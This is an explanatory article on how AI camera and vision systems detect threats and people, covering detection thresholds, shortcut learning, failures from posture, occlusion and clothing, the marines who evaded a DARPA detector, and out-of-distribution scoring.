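# Can AI tell a threat from a harmless sight?

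## What would it mean for a machine to grasp a threat?

Cameras connected to AI software now watch roads, shops, homes and school corridors, and people often install them hoping the software will warn of danger before anyone gets hurt. Some of these systems look for particular objects, such as guns, while others describe a whole scene in words. Either kind can be right about a dangerous scene for the wrong reason. If most of the gunmen in its training pictures stood in the dark, a model may learn to react to darkness. It will then raise the alarm over an empty car park at night and miss a gunman at noon. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Whether AI systems can judge what is dangerous, or only recognise patterns that usually go with danger, depends largely on how much of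 their success comes from shortcuts.

### From an image to a warning

A detector is a model that marks where objects of fixed kinds, such as people or guns, appear in an image and gives each one a score. Its makers train it on a large set of pictures in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and named it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes how one common design, the detection transformer, learns from these pictures. The model produces the same number of candidate boxes for every picture. Each candidate begins as a "query", a list of numbers that training has tuned to objects of certain sizes, places and kinds. The model updates the query with information from the image and turns it into a label plus the centre and size of a box. During training, a procedure finds the best overall match between the candidates and the human-drawn boxes, then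 adjusts the model to reduce the remaining differences.

A trained detector produces far more boxes than there are objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains that each box carries a confidence between 0 and 1. One step deletes duplicate boxes, and another removes most of the rest by keeping only those whose confidence reaches a threshold someone has chosen. Nothing in this procedure concerns danger. "Gun" is a label like "apple" or "bicycle", and a detector that has no label for a thing cannot report it.

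The choice of threshold decides which errors the user will live with. A miss is the absence of a warning when there is a threat or hazard, and a false alarm is a warning when there is none. Suppose a gun detector looks at six scenes, three of which contain a gun, and gives them these invented scores:

| Scene | Score for "gun" | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
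| Pistol in good light | 0.94 | correct warning | correct warning | correct warning |
| Phone held at arm's length | 0.71 | silence | false alarm | false alarm |
| Rifle half under a coat | 0.62 | miss | correct warning | correct warning |
| Folded umbrella | 0.48 | silence | silence | false alarm |
| Pistol far off in dim light | 0.29 | miss | miss | correct warning |
| Rolled-up poster | 0.12 | silence | silence | silence |
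| **Correct warnings out of all warnings** | | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

The bottom row gives the precision, the share of warnings that are correct. At a threshold of 0.8, the precision is perfect but the detector misses two guns. At 0.2, it catches all three guns but also raises alarms for the phone and the umbrella. No threshold gets all six scenes right, because the phone scores higher than two of the guns. A measure called AUC captures this fault in the ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Of the nine possible pairs of a gun scene and a gunless one, the detector ranks six correctly, so its AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

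Real detectors show the same trade-off. In tests of *CAppleNet* (2026), which finds the two ends of an apple on a sorting line, raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.60 increased precision from 0.89 to 0.96 but cut recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, from 0.92 to 0.80. The developers chose 0.15, partly because a missed end spoils the sorting decision that follows, which does more harm than an occasional false detection.

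A low threshold can also produce too many false alarms for the user to handle. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), a detector named RT-DETR-L, running at a threshold of 0.05, found 97% of the apples in a set of orchard pictures but made 5,061 false detections. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.22. Another detector found 96% of the apples at the same threshold with 745 false detections. RT-DETR-L still did very well on measures that combine results across all thresholds, so a buyer who looked only at those would not have expected so many false detections. High precision is even harder to maintain when looking for guns in a school, because guns are far rarer there than apples are on a tree.

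Some newer detectors accept a typed description of what to look for instead of a fixed list. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that with these detectors, the same object may score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another, so a score of 0.78 shouldn't be read as a 78% chance that the detection is correct. A threshold that suits one model and one wording can reject almost all of another model's detections.

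### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes its two main components: a visual encoder, which compresses the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which does most of the reasoning. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) explains how they are connected. The encoder produces one list of numbers for each patch of the image, and a small network called the projector converts each list into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the patches and the user's question as one sequence.

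This gives users much more freedom than a detector does. They can ask whether anyone in the kitchen is in danger, even if no engineer foresaw the question. They can also add facts that no camera shows, such as that the school is rehearsing a play. These facts are context, meaning the place, time, people, and events before and after an observation that change what it means.

A language model can often produce a plausible answer from the question alone. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* therefore pairs each test with a "blind" run, in which the same model gets the same question without the image, and reports the difference as the net effect of seeing. Vision-language models also miss threats and raise false alarms, like any other system. When such a model gives a verdict without a score, the wording of the request partly sets the threshold for an alarm. "Warn me if there is any chance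 of a weapon" should draw more alarms, both true and false, than "warn me only if you are sure".

### Threat, hazard and anomaly

A hazard is any source of possible harm, intended or not, such as a car cutting in or a pan on fire. A threat is a person or thing that may harm someone on purpose, given its means, intent and opportunity. A man with empty hands who shouts that he will shoot everyone has the intent but, for the moment, no means, while a surgeon has the means and opportunity to harm but no intent. The US Department of Homeland Security draws a similar distinction in its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010). It says that a threat, unlike a hazard, has a target, and that a threat combines intent with capability, whereas an adversary may have only the intent. The department's main definition of a threat is broader and includes natural events.

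Police officers use nearly the same elements. Savage (2023), writing for American officers, lists them as present ability, opportunity and apparent intent. California's penal code defines an imminent threat in those terms, according to Savage Training Group's *Your Tactics Their Laws* (2025). Intent cannot be seen directly, so an officer infers it from what a person says and does and from what happened earlier. A camera system may have to infer it from a few seconds of silent video.

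An anomaly is an unusual observation, whether or not it is dangerous. A man in a bear costume on a station platform is an anomaly, but he is almost certainly harmless. Hazards can also be routine, as when drivers speed past a school gate every morning. Research on video tends not to separate anomalies from threats. *Cerberus* (2025), a system for spotting anomalies, gives traffic accidents and violent behaviour as examples of unusual activity. *DeepSVU* (2026) takes its material on threats from two existing anomaly datasets and treats the anomaly categories, such as shootings and robberies, as types of threat. If a model does well on such material, we can't tell from its score whether it has learned to recognise a robbery or just commotion.

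*Cerberus* also gives an example in which context determines whether something is an anomaly at all. A general-purpose model that can identify accidents and assaults could easily overlook someone skateboarding in a pedestrian-only lane, because skateboarding looks normal unless one knows the lane's rule.

### One knife, three tasks

A large kitchen knife might be on a chopping board, in the hand of someone walking down a school corridor, or in a chef's bag on a train. A system meant to protect people must recognise the knife, judge the situation and choose a response.

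Recognising a knife is the same task in the kitchen and the corridor, so a good detector would label it in both. On the train, the knife is inside the bag, so an ordinary camera can't detect it.

Judging the situation takes facts that are mostly outside the picture, and English law shows how many. Under the *Criminal Justice Act 1988*, a person who has such a knife on school premises commits an offence, but has a defence if they can prove a good reason, including use at work, education, religion or national costume. A cook on the way to the canteen can therefore offer a defence that a pupil with a grudge can't. For the train, the government's guidance, *Selling, buying and carrying knives and weapons*, also lists work among the good reasons for carrying a knife in public, and leaves the decision to a court if the police bring a charge. Even a real job may not be enough, because the Magistrates'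 Association's *What constitutes a reasonable excuse for carrying an offensive weapon* reports a ruling that the defendant must also show that carrying the weapon was reasonable in the specific circumstances. A chef carrying the same bag could have a defence on the way to a shift but not in a pub at midnight.

The law also doesn't settle whether someone with a knife is dangerous. The chef in the pub may be breaking the law without threatening anybody. A man who picks up a knife in his own kitchen and advances on his wife is threatening her, even though he owns the knife legally.

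Choosing a response is a further step, which depends on the harm a mistake would do as well as on the judgement. In the corridor a teacher might walk over and ask, or the school might lock its doors and call the police. The Sheku Bayoh Inquiry's *Module 2 conflict management* (2023), a police training document released through a Scottish public inquiry into a death in police custody, separates judgement from response. Officers first assess a subject's capability and intent, then choose a proportionate strategy, which may aim to protect the subject as well as the public. A weapon detector wired straight to an alarm only recognises guns. Whoever wired it has already judged that every gun is a threat and has fixed the response for every future case.

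### Three tests that can be run

Researchers can trace some of what goes on inside a model, but nobody can point to the spot where it grasps a threat. They can, however, test its behaviour for three things that grasping a threat ought to bring with it:

- The verdict changes when the dangerous fact changes.
- The verdict stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes.
- The verdict is still right in unfamiliar cases.

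Tests of this kind have already been used on language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that changes a model's input and checks how its output changes, without examining the model's internals. The researchers tried it on commercial services that rate the tone of a text. When they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines, Google's service rated the tweet as clearly more positive in 35% of cases. When they swapped one place name for another, which should make no difference, its rating changed in 21% of cases. The method is still in use, though the versions of the services they tested date from 2019.

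To test whether a model responds to the dangerous fact, testers need matched pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that makes one of them dangerous. Two stills of a corridor might show the same boy in the same pose, with a knife in one and a ruler in the other. *SafetyPairs* (2025) contains more than 1,500 such pairs of pictures, though a content policy defines what counts as unsafe in them, which is quite different from physical danger like that in the corridor. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs that differ in one local item of the picture or the prompt.

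Pairs need careful scoring, because a model that calls everything dangerous gets one picture in every pair right and so scores 50%. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed a stricter rule, under which a model passes only if it is right about every member of a set of near-identical cases. The model that calls everything dangerous then scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes about a quarter of the pairs.

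A model could also do well on matched pairs by changing its verdict whenever anything changes. To check for this, testers can change irrelevant facts. The verdict should stay the same if the boy with the knife wears a red jumper instead of a blue one, has darker skin, or is filmed from the other side. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide beforehand which facts are irrelevant. The colour of a jumper clearly is, but a heavy coat in July may not be.

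The hardest test cases to supply are unfamiliar ones, called out-of-distribution because they are unlike the data the model was trained on. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection as its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these examples often share the training data's biases, so the score overstates how well the model will do in the real world. If the gunmen in the training pictures stood in the dark, those in the test pictures probably do too, and the test won't reveal that the model is relying on darkness. A fairer test would include gunmen in daylight, weapons absent from the training data, and people whose shape is hidden, such as the marines who reportedly approached a person detector under a cardboard box.

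### Passing and understanding

Some philosophers hold that a system could pass every such test and still understand nothing. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is never by itself enough for intentionality, the capacity of a mental state to be about something. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book to produce fluent Chinese answers without understanding them. One reply is that the program could understand if it ran in a robot that can see. Searle answered that symbols from a television camera are only more symbols, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts. He could say the same of a vision-language model that handles patches of an image as if they were words. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that two systems could be exactly alike in how they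 behave, and in how they would behave in other situations, while only one was intelligent, because intelligence depends on the processing behind the behaviour. If he is right, a harder test would not answer the objection. Both arguments are disputed. *Behaviorism and psychologism* traces the failing of Block's imaginary machine to its linguistic behaviour after all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes many critical replies to Searle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

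A head teacher deciding whether to rely on a camera system can leave that dispute open. Behavioural tests measure behaviour without settling what goes on inside, as *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) observes, and behaviour is what affects the pupils. The inner workings matter to the school mainly because they affect how the system will behave in cases nobody has tried, so the unfamiliar cases deserve the most weight of the three. A system that passes gives equally useful warnings even if Searle is right, and one that fails still sends the police to the pupil with the folded umbrella even if he is wrong.

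## Why can a box, a somersault or a costume hide a person from a detector?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, tells the story of the marines under the cardboard box in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, was developing a system to alert a squad in a city to people approaching it, as part of its Squad X programme. Phil Root, deputy director of one of the agency's offices, described a trial of the system to Scharre, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats his account. For six days, marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day they played a game, which any marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

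The system detected none of the eight marines who played. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole time, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which draws on an excerpt from the book, adds that the system stood in the middle of a roundabout and that little of the marine with the fir tree was visible except his smile.

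This is weak evidence. It is one man's recollection, retold by another, of one informal trial of one system, with no published data. The press accounts describe how five of the eight got through but leave out the other three. They also don't mention anyone walking up to the robot normally on the seventh day. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the system was working badly and would have missed anybody. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't show what AI could do in 2023.

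The story is still useful because the marines hid in three different ways. The somersaulting pair were in full view, but in a posture that the training data lacked. The pair under the box were out of sight. The man with the tree was upright, but his outline no longer looked like a man's. Researchers have measured the effects of posture, concealment and clothing separately, under much better conditions, and found that each can make a detector miss people.

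### What training controls

Let *x* be an image from the training collection and *y* the right answer for it, which might be a box around a person or "nobody here". The detector *f* turns an image into an answer *f(x)*, and a formula called the loss, ℓ, measures how wrong that answer is. Training changes the numbers inside the detector, a little at a time, so that the average loss over the examples falls. If the collection is large, this average is close to the expected error under the training distribution, which is the mix of situations that the examples came from:

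$$R_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The symbol E stands for an average over all the cases the distribution can produce, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. The squad's safety depends on a different quantity, the expected error under the deployment distribution, which is the mix of situations that the detector meets in use:

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{deploy}}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

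The two formulas are identical except for the distribution. If the detector meets the same mix in use as in training, a low first error brings a low second one. To see what happens otherwise, let *q* be the share of deployment cases that are of a kind absent from the training data:

$$R_{\text{deploy}}=(1-q)\,R_{\text{familiar}}+q\,R_{\text{new}}$$

Training reduces a detector's error on familiar cases. Its error on new cases may also be low if what it learned happens to apply to them, but training doesn't directly reduce that error. Suppose a hypothetical detector gets 2% of familiar cases wrong and 90% of new ones. If one case in a hundred is new, its overall error is 2.9%, which looks acceptable. In the marines' game, almost everyone who approached was a new kind of case, so this detector's error would have been close to 90%.

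The error on new cases is high, even though a somersaulting marine has the same arms and legs as a walking one, because the training data doesn't show which features of a person matter. In six days of film of walking marines, a tall, narrow outline probably predicted "person" very well, but so would a rule that recognised a human body in any position. If both rules make equally few errors on the film, minimising the average loss doesn't favour the second, and which one the detector learns depends on which is easier to pick up from pixels. If it learns the outline, it has learned a shortcut, the subject of Geirhos and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

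Root's explanation suggests that the Squad X detector relied on an upright outline, though nobody has shown this. "A tank looks like a tank, even when it's moving," he told Scharre, but a person walking looks different from a person standing.

### Cows on beaches, buses on their sides

Beery, Van Horn and Perona made an early controlled measurement of the problem in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), using pictures of wild animals from camera traps. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where they take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses a good angle. The researchers trained a classifier, a model that names what a picture shows, on animals at ten locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and from nine locations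 that were not in the training data.

The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures from the known locations and 41% of those from the new ones. The species were the same and the overall mix of animals was similar, so the most likely cause is the change in surroundings. The paper gives the example of a commercial service that correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture but failed on cows at the seaside.

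Background explains only part of the difference. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at known locations and 20% at new ones, still more than twice as high. Cropping removes most of the scenery but leaves the lighting, camera and viewing angle, which also vary between locations.

A year later, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a practical fix in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. A general detector first finds animals of any species, and a classifier, which must be trained on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region, then names them. They report that this gives accurate results in the new region. Moving between regions is still a research problem, and *WildIng* (2026), a model designed to handle it, was tested on two collections, one of which was the 2018 pictures.

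In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how an object's pose affects recognition. They used three-dimensional computer models of 30 things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, to make pictures against a plain background. A widely used Google classifier named 83% correctly when the objects were shown from ordinary viewpoints. When the researchers turned and moved the objects at random, it named 3.09% of the pictures of a typical object correctly. Turning an object by about ten degrees could be enough to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

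The 3% doesn't measure how often such a system would fail on a road, where few buses are upside down. In the same work, the classifier did far better on balls, which look much the same from every side. This suggests it had learned particular views of an object more than the object's shape. Adding the misclassified poses to the training data to repair the fault did little for other objects of the same kinds, so a classifier trained on one fire truck in odd positions still failed on a different fire truck in odd positions.

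### People who aren't upright

The classifier in those tests is long out of date, but detectors of people still show the pattern. The closest controlled parallel to the marines' somersaults comes from search and rescue, where the person being sought may be lying on the ground. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. They used a colour camera, a thermal camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They trained ten detectors on the full data, then trained all ten again on data that included no one lying down.

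The table shows the average precision of one detector for each sensor type. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all thresholds. In each cell, the first figure is for training with people lying down and the second is for training without them.

| Detector | Sensors | Lying | Walking | All postures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 23.8 / 0.1 | 62.5 / 62.6 | 53.4 / 49.4 |
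| BEVFusion | lidar, colour | 22.3 / 0.2 | 62.6 / 71.0 | 60.5 / 54.8 |
| Thermal PointPainting | lidar, thermal | 2.9 / 0.0 | 62.3 / 56.5 | 52.2 / 39.7 |
| PaintFusion | lidar, colour, thermal | 18.4 / 0.2 | 68.0 / 69.3 | 65.4 / 62.4 |

Without people lying down in the training data, none of the ten detectors scored above 0.3 on them. The scores for walking people mostly held up, and several rose. Detectors with a thermal camera failed as completely as the others, even though a person is just as warm lying down as standing. A buyer could easily overlook this failure by looking only at the overall scores in the last column. PaintFusion lost almost all of its ability to find people lying down, but its overall score fell by only three points.

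The scoring method may explain part of the collapse in performance. A detection counts only if its three-dimensional box closely matches the person's true one, so a detector that found a woman on the floor but drew an upright box around her would get no credit, even though the detection would still be useful to a rescuer. The best score with people lying down included was only 23.8, even though the training and test frames came from the same recordings, which should have made the test easier.

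Detectors trained on everyday photographs start with a similar gap. Ono (2025) reports in *HitoMi-Cam* that about 85% of the people in COCO, a large public collection that many detectors learn from, are upright. In a simulated rescue scene, the best of the ordinary detectors Ono tested reached an average precision of 53.8%. Ono's own system reached 93.5% by ignoring shape. It measures the light that each pixel reflects in four bands of wavelength and decides whether the pixel shows clothing fabric, so posture makes no difference. The system deliberately uses clothing instead of shape as a shortcut for finding people. Clothing usually means a person, but the system could presumably also report a shirt on a washing line, and the marines' box would defeat it too.

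A crouching person takes up less of the picture, and small figures are harder to detect, but size explained less than half of the effect of posture in one test. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) simulated building sites with workers standing, then produced the same scenes with the same workers in postures taken from real footage, including kneeling and bending. Their detector found 54.6% of the standing workers and about 17 percentage points fewer of the posed ones. In a subset of 130 workers who were clear of each other and of the picture's edge, the gap was 29 points. Shrinking the standing figures to the height of the posed ones reduced that gap to 18 points.

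These percentages are not reliable estimates for real sites. The detector was trained on only 200 photographs, and replacing one set of computer-generated standing workers with another also changed its recall by 17 points. The comparison between postures is more reliable because everything else in the scene stayed the same.

Much smaller differences in posture also affect detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in pictures from 31 European cities (*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, 2025). On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and together, as when waiting at a crossing, than for people whose legs were apart or bent. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, who are often crossing in front of the car.

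Rarity could explain the results for legs, since legs apart or bent are the more common posture in these pictures. But straight arms are three times as common as bent ones, and the detectors missed people with straight arms more often, so rarity is evidently not the only thing that matters. A bent arm may make a more distinctive outline.

### People partly out of sight

A car, a hedge or another person can hide part of a pedestrian. Researchers call this occlusion, and for years the usual tests gave it little weight. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025, written in 2022) collects the results of ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons, a set of European street scenes. The standard score covers only pedestrians who are at least 65% visible. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the detectors' miss rates were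 9% to 11% for these pedestrians and 33% to 53% for less visible ones. The researchers object that the standard score can leave out somebody standing directly in front of the car.

A more recent detector also missed more pedestrians when more of their bodies was hidden. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, trained it on KITTI, a collection of drives on German roads, and tested it on other pictures from the same collection. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones. All of these pictures were taken by day, and the training data contained plenty of people behind parked cars, so unfamiliar conditions don't explain the misses. Hiding part of a person removes information, and what remains may look like many other things.

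How often detectors miss a person depends heavily on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had a record of whether each of 17 points on the body was visible. On average, the eight detectors' miss rate rose by 21.1 percentage points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, by 12.2 points when a shoulder, elbow or wrist was hidden, and by only 4.7 points when an eye, ear or nose was hidden. A human observer, by contrast, can tell that somebody is there from just a head above a car bonnet.

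We can't conclude from this that the detectors relied on legs. A car that hides a man's ankles usually hides his knees and hips too, whereas his face can be out of sight merely because he is looking the other way. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the importance of a body part from how much of the body is hidden with it. It does show that people standing behind parked cars are among the pedestrians most at risk.

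The detectors also differed widely. At the same threshold, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians and lost about 6 points when an ankle was hidden, while MGAN missed 42% and lost about 32. Part of the difference may come from how each detector scales its confidence. Even so, occlusion doesn't have to cause losses as heavy as those most of these detectors show.

### People in the wrong clothes

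Many new cars brake automatically when their sensors detect a pedestrian in the way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested whether clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see also helps these systems. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the tests, in which three 2023 models drove at 25 miles per hour after dark toward a dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black trousers, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The researchers ran the tests with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level that American federal guidance recommends for crossings.

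The table shows each car's average speed reduction with low beams on. The three figures in each cell are for no street lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux. A figure below 100% means the car hit the dummy at least once.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
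| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 82%, 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, although both slowed for the same dummy in plain black under 20 lux of lighting. The strips help human drivers, who easily recognise the pattern of moving joints as a person walking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) suggest that the systems may have treated the bright strips as separate pieces instead of one human form. They don't know whether this is right, and because they tested whole cars, the fault could also lie in the cameras.

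The study was also limited to 167 trials with three cars, with at most three trials for each combination of conditions. The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers wear them on fluorescent fabric. The Subaru hit the dummy only once in 53 trials, so a car on sale in 2023 could already avoid it in nearly every test.

Testing bodies use dummies built to a common specification, and in the institute's own standard test the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage car makers to design for a narrow range of appearances. Like a training procedure, a company that tunes its system until it passes reduces errors on the cases in the test, but the test gives it no incentive to reduce errors on other cases.

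Results with real workwear are more mixed. AAA, the American motoring association, drove four 2024 and 2025 car models at a dummy at 40 kilometres per hour, with the dummy either in ordinary clothes or in the fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that road workers wear. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports five night-time runs for each car and outfit. The cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes in 12 of 20 runs. Earlier versions of the same four models had avoided it in none when AAA tested them in 2019.

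In workwear the total was 13 out of 20, so the clothing made almost no difference on average, but it made a large difference for some cars. The Chevrolet Malibu went from one success to three and the Tesla Model 3 from four to five, while the Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in both outfits. The Honda Accord went from two successes to none. It gave no warning and didn't brake in any of the five runs, although by day it had stopped for the same workwear every time. Five runs are too few for exact rates, but a road worker has reason to care more about the Honda's failures than about the average.

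Some clothing is designed to defeat detectors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested existing defences against it in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. Two people wore a specially designed shirt and trousers and turned in circles in front of a camera. The researchers counted the clothing as successful in an image if the detector didn't mark the wearer as a person with a confidence above 0.5. The clothing succeeded in 96.06% of the images against a detector with no defence, and in more than 64.84% against each of nine defended versions.

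The test used only two wearers and one underlying detector, whose design dates from 2015, so it doesn't show how a current commercial camera would perform. It does show that a defence can do well against the attacks its designers had in mind and fail against a different one. The marines exploited the same weakness with only a box and a tree. In both cases an opponent chose the detector's inputs, so engineers couldn't have sampled the deployment distribution in advance. Scharre makes this point about armies, and it applies equally to a burglar who knows where the camera is.

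### Would more varied training data solve this?

If the marines had spent a few of their six days crawling, rolling and carrying branches, the detector might have caught them. Several results support this idea. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) describes a small detector further trained on indoor scenes that included people lying or sitting on the floor. On test pictures from the same collection, it found 96% of the people in abnormal positions and 98% of the others. The test included only 360 people, but the two-point gap is much smaller than the drop Kramer and colleagues found when they left such people out of the training data.

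The choice of training data can also improve detection in places the data doesn't cover. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested their detectors on 350 street pictures from Lagos. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector trained on KITTI scored 0.88 on KITTI but only 0.45 in Lagos. The one trained on CityPersons scored 0.72 on CityPersons and 0.74 in Lagos. The two collections differ in size, crowding, variety, cameras and labelling, so we can't attribute the result to variety alone. Still, anyone who chose the detector with the higher score on its own dataset would have picked the worse one for Lagos.

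Easy substitutes for variety have worked less well. Developers often blank out parts of the training pictures so that the detector learns to recognize partly hidden people. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that this raised the score for the hardest KITTI pedestrians by 0.04 but didn't help with the hardest ones in CityPersons. It also didn't improve the KITTI detector's performance in Lagos.

Collecting the right footage may not be enough either, because useful examples can be discarded before training. Agarwal and colleagues, who work for a company that runs robots on solar-power sites, examined an automatic filter that discards people whose joints the software can't locate with confidence. Kneeling and bending workers are harder to reconstruct, and by four different checks they passed the filter at a quarter to two-thirds the rate of everyone else. Nobody has confirmed these checks by hand.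 If they are right, a company could film more kneeling workers and unintentionally discard most of the examples. The researchers recommend keeping a picture for training the detector whenever the box around the person is sound, even if the joints are uncertain.

Rare examples that survive the filtering may still have little effect on training. Kneeling and bending workers made up about 2% of that company's filtered collection. Training reduces the average error across all examples, and a detector that missed every one of these workers would add only about two percentage points to its miss rate on data with that mix. Engineers can give rare cases more weight, but only if they know which ones to look for, and they would have had to think of a man carrying a fir tree beforehand.

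Even when developers anticipate an unusual case, what the detector learns from it may not generalize. Alcorn and colleagues' fire trucks are the clearest example, though an old one, and detectors trained on data that included lying people still found them much less reliably than walking people. More data has made some new cases familiar, which helps a great deal when the cases are common and nobody is trying to hide. A rescue team can collect pictures of people on the ground, and a car maker can collect pictures of people in fluorescent jackets. But an army or a school that faces a determined intruder can't list in advance everything the intruder might try.

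The cardboard box poses a different problem, which no amount of training data will solve. In a single picture, a box with two marines under it can look exactly like an empty box. A detector must give identical images the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of the boxes. Movement gave the marines' box away, because nobody was visibly carrying it.

A sentry who had never seen a moving box would still know that boxes don't move by themselves and would go and look, but a detector of people has no label for a moving box. A system that flagged the box as unusual would at least have warned the squad, though it might also have flagged every carrier bag that blew across the roundabout.

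## Can a system notice that it is seeing something new, and would that be enough?

Flagging the marines' box as unusual would have been out-of-distribution detection, which means judging whether an input is unlike a model's training data. The usual method gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side, the system sends the image to a person or stops the robot instead of assigning an ordinary label. Developers can add most of these scoring methods to a finished model without retraining it.

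### Four ways to score novelty

The oldest method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score *f* for each label it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an image when the highest of these probabilities is low. Suppose a classifier that knows only people, trees and vehicles sees the marine dressed as a fir tree, and gives him these invented raw scores:

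| Label | Raw score *f* | *e* to the power *f* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2.72 | 0.046 |
| Tree | 4 | 54.60 | 0.926 |
| Vehicle | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.028 |

The highest probability is about 0.93, so a system that flags anything below 0.8 labels him a tree and doesn't flag him. Softmax divides all the probability among the known labels, so a label that scores well above the others gets a high probability even when none of them fits.

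Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the probabilities were misleading. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But they found the probabilities still useful for ranking images, because familiar images usually got even higher ones. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, the AUC for telling familiar images from novel photographs of scenes was 0.95.

The energy score uses something that softmax discards, the overall size of the raw scores:

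$$E=-\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$$

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar images, so a high energy suggests novelty. The man in the tree costume has an energy of −4.08. Adding 5 to all three of his raw scores would leave his probabilities unchanged but lower his energy to −9.08. An energy score would therefore flag him if real trees usually had energies near −9, but not if their energies were near −4.

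Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a familiar image and a novel one that received almost equal confidence (1.0 and 0.99) but clearly different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many novel ones also passed. Averaged over six collections of novel images, 51% passed when the threshold was based on confidence (the highest probability), and 33% passed when it was based on energy. AUC improved by only about 0.01 on average, and it got worse on two of the six collections.

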